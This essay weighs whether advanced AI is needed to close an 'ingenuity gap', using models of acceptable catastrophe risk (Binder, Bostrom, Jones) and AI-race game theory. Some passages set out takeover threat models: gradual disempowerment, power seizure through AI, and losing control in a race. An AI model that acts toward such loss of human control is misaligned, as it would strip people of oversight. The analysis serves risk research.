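Delays build up quickly when claims grow faster than decisions. Suppose a tribunal receives 10,000 claims a year and decides all of them. AI then raises claims by 40 percent and decisions by 20 percent. The tribunal decides more claims than before, but its backlog grows by 2,000 a year, and after five years a new claimant waits ten months.

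Some of the extra claims are a good thing. When an employer cheats a worker who can't afford a lawyer, AI lets her bring her grievance to a tribunal. Her claim adds to the tribunal's workload, but the problem behind it already existed. Caseloads therefore overstate how much AI has raised the need for ingenuity, unless most of the extra claims are worthless or the delays hurt people who would have filed anyway.

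### A century of challenges in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse worry about a much larger version of this mismatch. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Each new technology brings decisions with it, so people would have to make a century's worth of decisions in those ten years.

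Nuclear weapons would have been harder to govern if the events of the twentieth century had happened ten times faster while people still thought, argued and voted at their usual pace. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States bombed Hiroshima six years and eight months later. At ten times the speed, that gap would have been eight months. The 23 years from Hiroshima to the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have shrunk to a little over two, and the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis to about 31 hours.

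MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring challenges such as new weapons of mass destruction, small groups using AI to seize power, disputes over resources in space, and the question of what rights digital minds should have. They think people could leave some of these problems until better AI is available to help. But others may arrive before AI is good enough or trusted enough to help, and early decisions about who controls the most powerful systems could be very hard to reverse. They therefore want governments to start preparing now.

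Their timetable depends on how fast technology advances outside the computer. If clinical trials and factories delay AI's benefits, they should delay many of its dangers too, since a new weapon also needs testing and manufacture. Institutions would then have more time than the compressed century suggests, though much less for dangers from software, which needs no factory. Both of the OpenAI break-ins involved only software.

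### Institutions that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower problem in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because these systems depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People can therefore put pressure on an institution by withdrawing their labour, money or cooperation, even where they have no vote.

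If AI does most of that work, the pressure weakens. A government that gets its revenue from taxing a few AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and a government whose police and clerks are machines doesn't have to fear a strike. Each change can also speed up the others. Companies that rely less on people can lobby for rules that suit them, and AI-made media can then make those rules seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could permanently lose control of their future this way, even if no AI system tried to take over.

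Oil-rich countries give some idea of how this might work. Many governments that live on oil money rather than taxes are unresponsive to their citizens. Norway is an exception because it had a strong democracy before it found oil and put much of the money into a public fund. This suggests that institutions can survive when a government no longer depends economically on its citizens, if people build them in time. But Norwegians could still strike and refuse to pay taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a world where neither would matter much.

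Another answer is that AI that faithfully serves its users could speak up for them. An assistant might read every bill before parliament and warn a citizen about any that would hurt her. But she would still need some way to make the government listen.

If this argument is right, AI would increase the need for ingenuity, because people would need new ways to hold institutions to account. It would also reduce the supply, because people would lose some of the bargaining power that lets them get reforms adopted. The argument is a forecast, since governments and firms still depend heavily on human work, and the oil comparison is the closest thing to evidence for it.

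### Electricity and memory chips

Ecological critics make the simpler objection that AI will speed up whatever people are already doing. Richard Heinberg, who writes about energy and the limits to growth, argued in a 2023 essay for Common Dreams that people need to slow down, and that AI could instead bring them to the edge of the cliff sooner. In his example, AI makes energy production more efficient, so energy gets cheaper and people find more uses for it. He calls this the Jevons paradox.

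A 2021 review by Paul Brockway and colleagues found that economies may lose more than half of the energy savings they expect from efficiency, because people respond by using more. That is a serious loss, but part of the saving may survive. Heinberg's example is stronger because cheaper production gives people a direct reason to use more energy. The harm this does depends on whether the energy is clean.

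In early 2026 Hagens, who hosts the podcast The Great Simplification, complained that Amodei's essay on the dangers of AI contained almost nothing about energy, water, materials or ecological limits. He said the AIs in Amodei's "country of geniuses" would run in buildings full of copper and silicon and compete with everyone else for electricity. He thinks most harm comes from bad incentives and captured institutions, which more intelligence would not fix. He also asks whether AI might push the world towards its limits instead of away from them.

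According to Hagens, Amodei imagines economies growing by 10 to 20 percent a year. At 10 percent, output doubles about every seven years. If resource use per dollar of output fell by 2 percent a year, total resource use would still double in a little over nine years. To keep total use level, resource use per dollar would have to fall by about 9 percent a year. AI might help engineers achieve that, but the world has cut its carbon emissions per dollar far more slowly.

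So far AI's demand for electricity is modest worldwide but heavy in particular places, so the planning problems fall on a few grids. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres, which do much besides AI, had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. It expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, just under 3 percent. That increase would be less than a tenth of the growth in world demand. In Ireland, however, data centres already used 22 percent of metered electricity in 2024.

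The shortage of memory chips is more immediate, because AI data centres compete for them with the makers of phones and computers. Android Authority reports a forecast that this could make phones up to 30% more expensive in 2027 (*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, 2026). That matters for the ingenuity gap because many people in poor countries use a cheap phone to reach a bank, a clinic or a government office. High prices should encourage chip makers to expand, as Simon would have predicted, but a new factory takes years to build.

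### AI as a defender

AI can reduce the need for ingenuity as well as raise it. For example, a farmer who knows when the monsoon will arrive has an easier decision, and if a cipher fails during testing, engineers never have to replace it across the internet. The Australian review recommended that government agencies use more AI to defend themselves, alongside older measures such as replacing outdated technology.

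AI can already repair software. The American defence research agency DARPA ran a contest in which automated systems looked for flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs. In the final in August 2025, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads work on curl, a free program that transfers data on billions of devices, has seen both effects. By mid-2025, only about 5 percent of that year's reports to his team's reward scheme had described real security flaws, and many of the rest were AI-written nonsense. He closed the scheme in January 2026. But in September 2025, a researcher using AI tools had sent him a list of suspected bugs that led to about 50 repairs. The technology was similar in both cases, but the results differed because the researcher knew enough to use it well.

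Defenders have the advantage when they can check a system before releasing it, as NIST could with HAWK, but attackers have it with old systems, because they need to find only one flaw while defenders have to fix them all and persuade every user to install the fixes. Defence may benefit in the long run as new software replaces old, though the transition could be difficult for agencies that rely on systems several decades old.

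AI's effect on emissions also depends on how widely people put it to use. The International Energy Agency calculated that wide adoption of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 5 percent in 2035, a reduction far larger than the emissions from data centres. It added that nothing at present ensured such wide adoption.

### What data would show

The best available test is whether institutions are keeping up with particular kinds of work.

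| What to measure | Sign that institutions are keeping up | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that courts and agencies receive and decide | Waiting times fall and successful appeals do not rise | Staff can clear a backlog by deciding carelessly |
| Time from finding a software flaw to most users installing the repair | It falls faster than the time attackers take to exploit a flaw | Attackers conceal flaws they know about |
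| Incidents per million hours of AI agents' work | The rate falls faster than use grows | Companies may not report every incident |
| Time from a new kind of incident to a working rule | Rules take effect before the next such incident | A quick rule may be a bad one |
| Data centres' demand and new clean power on the same grid | Clean supply grows faster than demand | Other users may lose power they would have had |

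Trends alone would not show what AI had caused. A government could give AI tools to some tribunals a year before others, choosing the first group at random, as Andhra Pradesh did with its payment cards. Comparing the two groups would show how much AI speeds up decisions. Estimating how many extra claims AI leads to would be harder, because people everywhere can use it to write them. Tribunals could, however, ask claimants whether they used AI.

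Some of these figures already exist. Courts count their cases, and grid operators know how much power data centres use. The biggest gap in the data is incident rates, because companies may disclose only some incidents, as California alleges OpenAI did. The Australian review asked the government to consider making companies report incidents by a deadline, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no such duty.

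## How much AI risk the belief would justify

Someone who believes that only advanced AI can close the ingenuity gap still has to decide how much alignment risk to accept for it. The acceptable risk is very small if the unsolved problems would do only modest harm, but it might be large if they are likely to end in a global catastrophe, because people who wait for safer AI remain exposed to other dangers. With a few assumptions, we can calculate how much risk is acceptable.

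### A rule for waiting

The approach comes from a simple model that Damon Binder published in 2021. Each year without advanced AI brings a chance *h* of catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. This is the background risk. Launching advanced AI brings a single chance *p* of catastrophe, which safety research reduces at a rate *g* a year for as long as people wait. If the launch goes well, AI ends the background risk for good. People who launch after *t* years therefore avoid both kinds of catastrophe with probability

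*e*<sup>*−ht*</sup> *× (1 − p)*

Waiting another year cuts the AI risk by about *g × p*. It costs about *h × (1 − p)*, since a background catastrophe only takes away a future that AI would not have destroyed anyway. Waiting pays as long as the first amount is larger, which is true until

*p = h / (g + h)*

Suppose AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. If background risk is 0.1 percent a year, people should wait about 30 years, until AI risk falls to about 1 percent. Waiting raises their chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80 to 96 percent. If background risk is 1 percent a year, they should wait only about 8 years and accept an AI risk of about 9 percent. Their chance of avoiding catastrophe then rises only to 84 percent.

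The starting level of AI risk doesn't affect how much risk to accept, only how long it takes for the risk to fall to that level. With background risk at 0.1 percent, people would wait 23 years if AI risk started at 10 percent and 43 years if it started at 75 percent.

The rate of safety progress matters more, but as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, no one has measured how much safety research reduces AI risk. In Gan's own scenario, which relies on the judgements of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, AI risk halves every 2.9 months if a company puts all its computing power into safety. At that rate, the wait would be about two years with background risk at 0.1 percent, and under a year and a half at 1 percent.

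Very slow progress on AI safety can also shorten the wait. If AI risk fell by only 2 percent a year and background risk were 1 percent a year, the acceptable AI risk would be 33 percent. People who start at 20 percent should then launch at once, because waiting would reduce AI risk too little to make up for the background risk.

In the extreme case where safety research achieves nothing, the rule justifies accepting any AI risk short of certain doom. This counterintuitive result follows from the assumption of a constant background risk, which makes catastrophe certain eventually, so any chance of escape is better than none. The conclusion fails if people have another way to reduce background risk.

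### When something else can lower the risk

If reforms can lower background risk, people should wait longer before launching advanced AI. If governments could halve this risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, perhaps by controlling dangerous pathogens better, people should wait about 14 years instead of 8 and accept an AI risk of about 5 percent instead of 9. If governments could get background risk down to 0.1 percent, people should wait 30 years. The case for an early launch therefore depends on the claim that only advanced AI can lower background risk.

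Advanced AI might also leave some of the background risk in place. If it lowers the yearly risk from *h* to *h₁*, people who want civilisation to last as long as possible should wait until

*p = (h − h₁) / (g + h)*

If background risk is 1 percent and AI would remove only half of it, that would justify an AI risk of about 4.5 percent and a wait of about 15 years. The figures are nearly the same when reforms remove half the background risk, because that also leaves only half for AI to remove.

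By contrast, the belief that problems are outrunning solutions can justify more AI risk, though background risk has to rise steeply to make a large difference. If background risk started at 0.1 percent and doubled every ten years, people should wait about 18 years instead of 30 and launch when AI risk is a little over 3 percent.

Some evidence suggests that people can lower these dangers without AI. They have eradicated smallpox, protected the ozone layer, and cut the world's stock of nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. The warhead cuts probably haven't reduced the risk of catastrophe in proportion, since a war fought with a fraction of the remaining weapons could still be disastrous.

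### Estimates of background risk

Nearly all of the background risk comes from human activity. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. This is mildly encouraging, because people have more control over the dangers they create than over natural ones.

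Estimates of the total risk vary widely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's risk in their model at 0.1 percent a year, to match a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in his review of climate change. Stern assumed that figure rather than measuring it, because he needed a reason to discount the distant future slightly.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something equally permanent, at one in six over the next century. He put the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten, which leaves roughly 7 percent for everything else. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists gave a median estimate of 6 percent for human extinction by 2100, with 3 percent from AI. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave 1 percent, with about 0.4 percent from AI. The highest total comes from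 a survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes, where the median estimates were 19 percent for extinction by 2100 and 5 percent for extinction caused by AI.

The table turns these figures into yearly rates and applies the waiting rule, with AI risk starting at 20 percent and falling by 10 percent a year. Subtracting the AI estimate from the total is approximate because medians don't add up exactly.

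| Source | Background risk per year | AI risk to accept | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.008% | 0.08% | 55 years |
| Specialists, 2022 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 39 years |
| Ord | 0.07% | 0.7% | 34 years |
| Stern | 0.1% | 1% | 30 years |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 0.16% | 1.6% | 25 years |

The highest estimate is about twenty times the lowest, and none can draw on past human extinctions, because there have been none. Even so, none of the estimates would justify an AI risk of 2 percent or more. The astronomer Martin Rees was more pessimistic in 2003, giving present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. Even odds imply a risk of about 0.7 percent a year, which would justify an AI risk of about 7 percent. But his odds covered the fall of civilisation from any cause, which need not mean human extinction.

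That difference matters for the ingenuity gap because most of the harms that Homer-Dixon and Tainter describe, such as deepening poverty, failed states and the loss of complexity, are terrible but not necessarily permanent. The rule treats background and AI catastrophes as equally bad, so someone who thinks a collapse would be a tenth as bad as extinction should count a 1 percent yearly chance of collapse as roughly 0.1 percent.

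Background risk would have to be 2.5 percent a year to justify launching immediately at an AI risk of 20 percent. That means a 92 percent chance of catastrophe within a century. All of these estimates are far lower. But if the average person alive today has about 40 years left, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes, then 2.5 percent is also that person's yearly risk of dying, and Bostrom bases his case for moving fast on this risk.

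### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill her or give her many healthy years, but without it she will die fairly soon. She could wait for a better surgeon, but she might die first. Bostrom prefers this to the common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, while about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

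He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

*(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40*

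This holds for any AI risk below about 97 percent. That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended life by only 20 years, from 40 to 60, the threshold would be about 33 percent. If it also made life twice as good, the threshold would be about 67 percent.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while AI gets safer. He uses the same formula as for AI that removes only part of the background risk, but *h* is now the yearly risk of dying from any cause (2.5 percent) and *h₁* is that risk after a successful launch (0.07 percent). If AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is about eight months. The results for a starting risk of 50 percent show how much the best wait depends on safety progress and on discounting (giving less weight to later years).

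| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best wait, no discounting | AI risk at launch | Best wait, 3% discounting | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 29 years | 37% |
| 5% | 9 years | 32% | 15 years | 23% |
| 10% | 9 years | 19% | 11 years | 15% |
| 50% | 4 years | 3% | 4 years | 3% |

Discounting lengthens most of these waits because it reduces the value of the centuries people hope to gain far more than the value of the next few decades. It can shorten them if life after a successful launch would be much better than life now, since an impatient person would want that better life to start soon. People may also value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth, and few would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left. Allowing for this makes Bostrom's model somewhat more cautious, but it still seldom favours waiting for many decades.

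Safety research probably won't advance at a steady rate. Until advanced AI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects weeks or months of very fast progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, then a slowdown as researchers use up the easier ideas.

A pause therefore does the most good between building advanced AI and putting it into wide use. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts a few months to a few years, and it can be worth hurrying to reach that stage. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would also base the launch date on safety test results instead of fixing it in advance. He warns that a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by driving research into secret programmes or becoming a permanent ban.

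### Ordinary death, not failing societies

This argument has little to do with an ingenuity gap. It would hold almost as well in a world with excellent institutions and no threat of war or collapse, because people there would still grow old. By Homer-Dixon's 1995 standard, ageing does not create a gap, since it leaves nobody worse off than before.

The gap makes little difference to the acceptable AI risk. If AI risk falls by 10 percent a year and there is no discounting, adding Stern's 0.1 percent to the 2.5 percent risk of death raises the acceptable risk from 18.6 to 19.2 percent. Somebody who accepts Bostrom's framework would therefore want to launch at nearly the same time whether or not society was keeping up with its problems.

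Bostrom's argument does depend on its own necessity claim, that nothing else will extend life by much in time. He acknowledges that if people were confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, when AI would be far safer. He also allows that such a breakthrough could come from AI built for narrower tasks, but he does not estimate how likely it is. This omission is serious because someone who thinks ordinary medicine or Aguirre's Tool AI could slow ageing within a few decades should be willing to wait much longer.

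### Who bears the risk

In one of Bostrom's footnotes, *p* can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. One of his readers noticed that, by the first model's standard, an act almost everybody would call an atrocity could then be an improvement. Killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years would give an average of 42 years each, slightly more than the 40 they have now.

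Bostrom replied that he never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The first model shows only that developing advanced AI would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level, and it leaves out who gains, who loses and how much people value very long lives. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected numbers match. This is a fair defence of the first model, but the objection also applies to the later models, in which risks such as 37 percent are still acceptable when safety progress is slow.

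Averages also hide differences between living people. Under Bostrom's formula, with AI risk falling by 10 percent a year and no discounting, a person who expects to live 10 more years should accept an AI risk of about 48 percent, while someone who expects to live 60 more years should accept only about 13 percent. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But a failed launch would also kill the young, who would have gained the most from waiting.

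The model omits a larger group altogether. Bostrom counts only people who already exist and leaves future generations to later work. Extinction is therefore bad in the model because everyone alive loses their remaining years, but not because future people would never be born. Counting future people removes ordinary death from *h*, since it doesn't end humanity, and *h* shrinks back to something like 0.1 percent. With AI risk starting at 20 percent and falling by 10 percent a year, the best wait then rises from eight months to about 30 years.

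Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even a very long delay can be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if it makes extinction less likely. He has told critics of the new paper that its narrower view isn't his whole position and that it is worth working out what each view implies. He also observed that governments spend far more on living citizens than on the distant future. They do, but this doesn't show that living people would be content for humanity to end with them. Many care about their grandchildren, including ones not yet born.

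In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects to Bostrom's whole method, complaining that it adds up years of well-being and mostly ignores what people want. He expects that an average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. He also fears that policymakers will take the calculations literally.

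Bostrom states that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A defender could add that people would also die during a delay, and that they haven't agreed to that either. But the two cases are not quite alike, because people have always died of old age without anyone choosing it for them, while a failed launch would be the act of a few companies or governments. It is therefore reasonable to ask for consent before a launch, even if it would be hard to organise.

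### How much risk growth is worth

Many people who worry about an ingenuity gap expect stagnation or decline rather than extinction. The economist Charles Jones, who also worked on the falling productivity of research, offers a way to weigh living standards against survival. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, final version 2024), he asks how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth.

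In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of ending humanity. Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. An extra year of AI therefore brings a gain worth 10 percent of consumption and an expected loss worth 6 percent, so the gain justifies the risk. But as people get richer, they value their lives more and additional consumption less. They should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

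How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of income adds as much to well-being as the last, and people should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and running a one-in-three risk of extinction. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and would have run a total risk of 4 percent. If AI carried a 2 percent chance of extinction each year instead of 1 percent, the expected loss would be 12 percent of consumption, so they should never start.

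His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at launch, as in the waiting rule. He uses it to calculate the highest risk worth taking.

| What a successful launch brings | Risk aversion close to 1 | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

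When risk aversion is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) likewise finds very little tolerance for extinction risk when risk aversion is above 1. Longer life isn't subject to that limit, and people can compare it directly with the chance of dying. The same effect drives Bostrom's results.

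Jones assumes that incomes would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, so his economy has essentially no ingenuity gap. Changing that assumption in his formula shows how much more risk the belief in a gap would justify. With risk aversion of 2 and no effect of AI on death rates, the acceptable risk is 4.9 percent under Jones's growth assumption. It rises to about 12 percent if incomes would stop growing immediately without AI, and to about 27 percent if they would shrink by 1 percent a year.

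The belief therefore matters much more here than in Bostrom's model, but only if it holds that incomes will stagnate or fall from now on, that no reform can prevent this, and that AI would restore rapid growth. The evidence on research productivity suggests something milder. In Jones's own model of a shrinking population, incomes rise by another 60 to 90 percent before leveling off.

His calculation also leaves out the option of waiting, and he notes that delaying until AI is safer may be best. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added pauses to the model and corrected an error in the code, then found that pausing is better under some assumptions.

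### Could faster growth be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner question whether there is a trade-off between growth and survival. Jones compares AI with a world that is safe without it, but if dangerous technologies already exist, halting technological development is dangerous too. Suppose humanity faces a yearly risk of 0.1 percent until it develops better defences, which takes 100 years at the present pace. The total risk is about 9.5 percent. If all technology advanced twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 50 years and the total risk would be about 4.9 percent. If development stopped, humanity would face the yearly risk forever.

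Trammell and Aschenbrenner also expect growth to make people more careful. A poor society accepts dangerous technologies because it badly needs what they produce. As it grows richer, it has less use for more consumption and more to lose, so it spends more on safety. Yearly risk can then rise for a time and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In one simulation, yearly risk is about 0.1 percent today and starts to fall after roughly 25 years, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ahead by ten years of technological progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The direction of this change matters more than its size, because they chose some settings to make the illustration clear.

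*Differential technological development* had applied similar reasoning to AI itself. Using answers from the 2008 conference survey, it found that getting advanced AI sooner could easily reduce people's total exposure to the most extreme risks, because they would spend less time exposed to the risks that don't come from AI.

But the argument is weaker for AI than for growth in general. It works best when the danger comes from living with a technology, as with nuclear arsenals, because faster progress then shortens the period of exposure. Much of the danger from advanced AI may instead come from building and launching it. Doing that sooner wouldn't reduce the risk if the risk is fixed, and would increase it if safety research needs time. The basic result also assumes that all technologies speed up together. AI could raise the total risk if it advanced the design of new pathogens faster than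 the design of vaccines.

The philosopher David Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2020. According to a summary of Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward*, the model tied risk to how much people consume, while the most worrying risks probably come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model answers him by making risk depend on technology as well as policy. The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that total risk is typically lowest when technology grows at a rate above zero, and that this rate may easily be high.

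According to the 2024 version, faster development usually does raise the total risk when policy fails in a sufficiently extreme way or when speed itself adds to the danger. Anyone who thinks the ingenuity gap lies mainly in institutions has reason to fear such a policy failure, because a rich society becomes safer only if its government can turn the demand for safety into rules that work. Speed itself would add to the danger if, for example, developers launched advanced AI before safety research was ready.

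## How the belief affects the race to build AI

The waiting rule gives the best delay for people who can decide together when to launch advanced AI. But several companies and at least two governments decide separately, and if one waits, another may launch first. This creates racing pressure, the incentive to build faster and less carefully because others are building too. The necessity claim could increase or reduce that pressure, partly because people often merge it with a different belief about who should build AI.

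### Building it soon and building it first

Someone who accepts the necessity claim thinks that somebody must build advanced AI soon, while someone else may think only that "we" must build it before our rivals do. Suppose a medical researcher holds the first belief and a general holds the second. If a rival pulls ahead, the researcher should be pleased, and might even send over her best ideas, while the general would be alarmed. But the general could accept a permanent ban on advanced AI if inspectors could verify that the other side obeyed it. The researcher could not, because nobody would get the cures she believes require it.

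In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to advanced AI before it did. This is what acting on the researcher's belief might look like. More recent statements sound closer to the general's view. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), both Amodei and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, say that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing advanced AI before authoritarian ones do.

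The belief that a country needs advanced AI soon and the belief that it must build it first can support each other. Many countries can use the same idea, so a cancer drug that a Chinese AI designed would cure Americans too, but only if China shared it. Someone who expects a rival country to withhold the benefits, or to use AI to dominate other countries, has a reason to want their own country to build AI soon and before the rival does.

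In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that racing to be first carries three risks: the United States might lose, a country afraid of falling permanently behind might start a war, and everyone might lose control of the AI. They see reasons to doubt that a government would attack over AI today, since officials tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. The risk of an attack would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself.

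### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how competition reduces safety. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

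A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But each of the *n* teams would have won one time in *n* anyway, so the extra risk costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

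*s = μ / (e × n)*

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Safety therefore falls as teams multiply or grow more hostile. It rises with *μ*, because cutting corners gains a team little when capability counts for a great deal.

The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 1, which means that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest.

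| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The teams are safest when they know least about their own and each other's progress. A team that knows it is behind cuts corners on safety to catch up, and a leader that sees a close rival does the same to stay ahead. AI companies publish test scores for their models, so they probably know a fair amount about each other's progress. An agreement to slow down could add to the danger, because inspectors would have to find out how far each side had got. If the agreement then collapsed, the teams would race with better information than before. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes trust harder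 to build.

The model assumes that the race has a single finish line and that precautions only slow a team down, although customers may prefer a reliable product. More importantly here, the teams in the model care who builds AI and whether it works, but not when it arrives, so the model can't represent the belief that somebody must build it soon.

### A game with two developers

A simple game with invented payoffs accounts for the harm caused by delay. Two developers can each build AI slowly or fast. A successful launch is worth 100, split between them, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. If both go slowly, the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent, so each expects half of 95, or 47.5. If both go fast, the risk is 20 percent and each expects 40. If only one goes fast, the risk is 12 percent, and the faster developer gets 70 percent of the expected 88.

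If both developers go slowly, everyone also waits longer for solutions to the problems AI would solve. In the game, this delay lowers each developer's payoff by *d*. The reduction doesn't apply if either developer goes fast, because AI then arrives early.

| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | Each gets 47.5 − *d* | A gets 26.4, B gets 61.6 |
| A goes fast | A gets 61.6, B gets 26.4 | Each gets 40 |

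When *d* is 0, each developer does better by going fast whatever the other does. Going fast gets it 61.6 instead of 47.5 if the other doesn't go fast, and 40 instead of 26.4 if the other does. Both therefore go fast and get 40, though each would get 47.5 if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual remedy is an enforceable agreement, which here would gain each developer 7.5.

If *d* is 5, each developer gets only 2.5 more by keeping the agreement than by racing. If *d* is 10, each would get 37.5 by keeping it and 40 by racing, so neither wants it. Once *d* exceeds 7.5, the belief that the world can't wait removes the motive to agree, even though the developers are no more hostile to each other than before and the payoffs of 61.6, 26.4 and 40 are unchanged.

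The threshold comes from how much going slowly reduces the risk of catastrophe. The reduction is 15 percentage points, and each developer's half share is worth 50, so the extra safety is worth 7.5 to each developer.

Even a weaker belief makes an agreement harder to keep. A developer who secretly goes fast while the other goes slowly gains 14.1 when *d* is 0 and 19.1 when *d* is 5, so the penalty for cheating has to be larger. A single believer can also block a deal. If one developer puts *d* at 10 and the other at 0, the believer will refuse the deal unless the other offers something in return, such as a larger share of the profits.

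How large *d* should be depends on what dangers people think they face while they wait. If going slowly takes ten extra years and a background catastrophe would wipe out the payoff, the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1 percent a year puts *d* at about 0.5. A background risk of 1 percent a year, well above most published estimates, puts it at 4.5. In both cases, developers still have a reason to agree. Counting ordinary deaths at 2.5 percent a year, as Bostrom does, raises *d* to 10.5 and removes that reason. An ingenuity gap alone would therefore seldom justify refusing an agreement, though developers act on their own estimate of *d*, which may be much larger.

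### Official reasons for speed

American policy documents tie speed to both rivalry and large benefits. *Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025, opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It then promises that victory will bring new materials, drugs and sources of energy, and calls this opportunity "ours to seize, or to lose". The wording suggests that the benefits depend on coming first. Military advantage and profits do depend on who wins, but most of the benefits from a new drug or a better battery do not.

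The plan has broader aims than its title suggests. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy kept in a database of AI policies, acknowledges that experts poorly understand how leading AI systems work internally, and it calls for research on how to interpret and control them. It also says that slow adoption, more than any lack of models, keeps people from getting the full benefit of AI. That supports the view that the shortage is in putting ideas to use, and it is an odd reason to race to build more powerful models.

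In November 2025 President Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an order creating a national programme of AI research. The programme is supposed to "solve the most challenging problems of this century", with urgency comparable to the Manhattan Project's. The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 challenges and 270 days to try to demonstrate the programme's computing platform on one of them. The fields it names, which include biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, all call for technical ingenuity.

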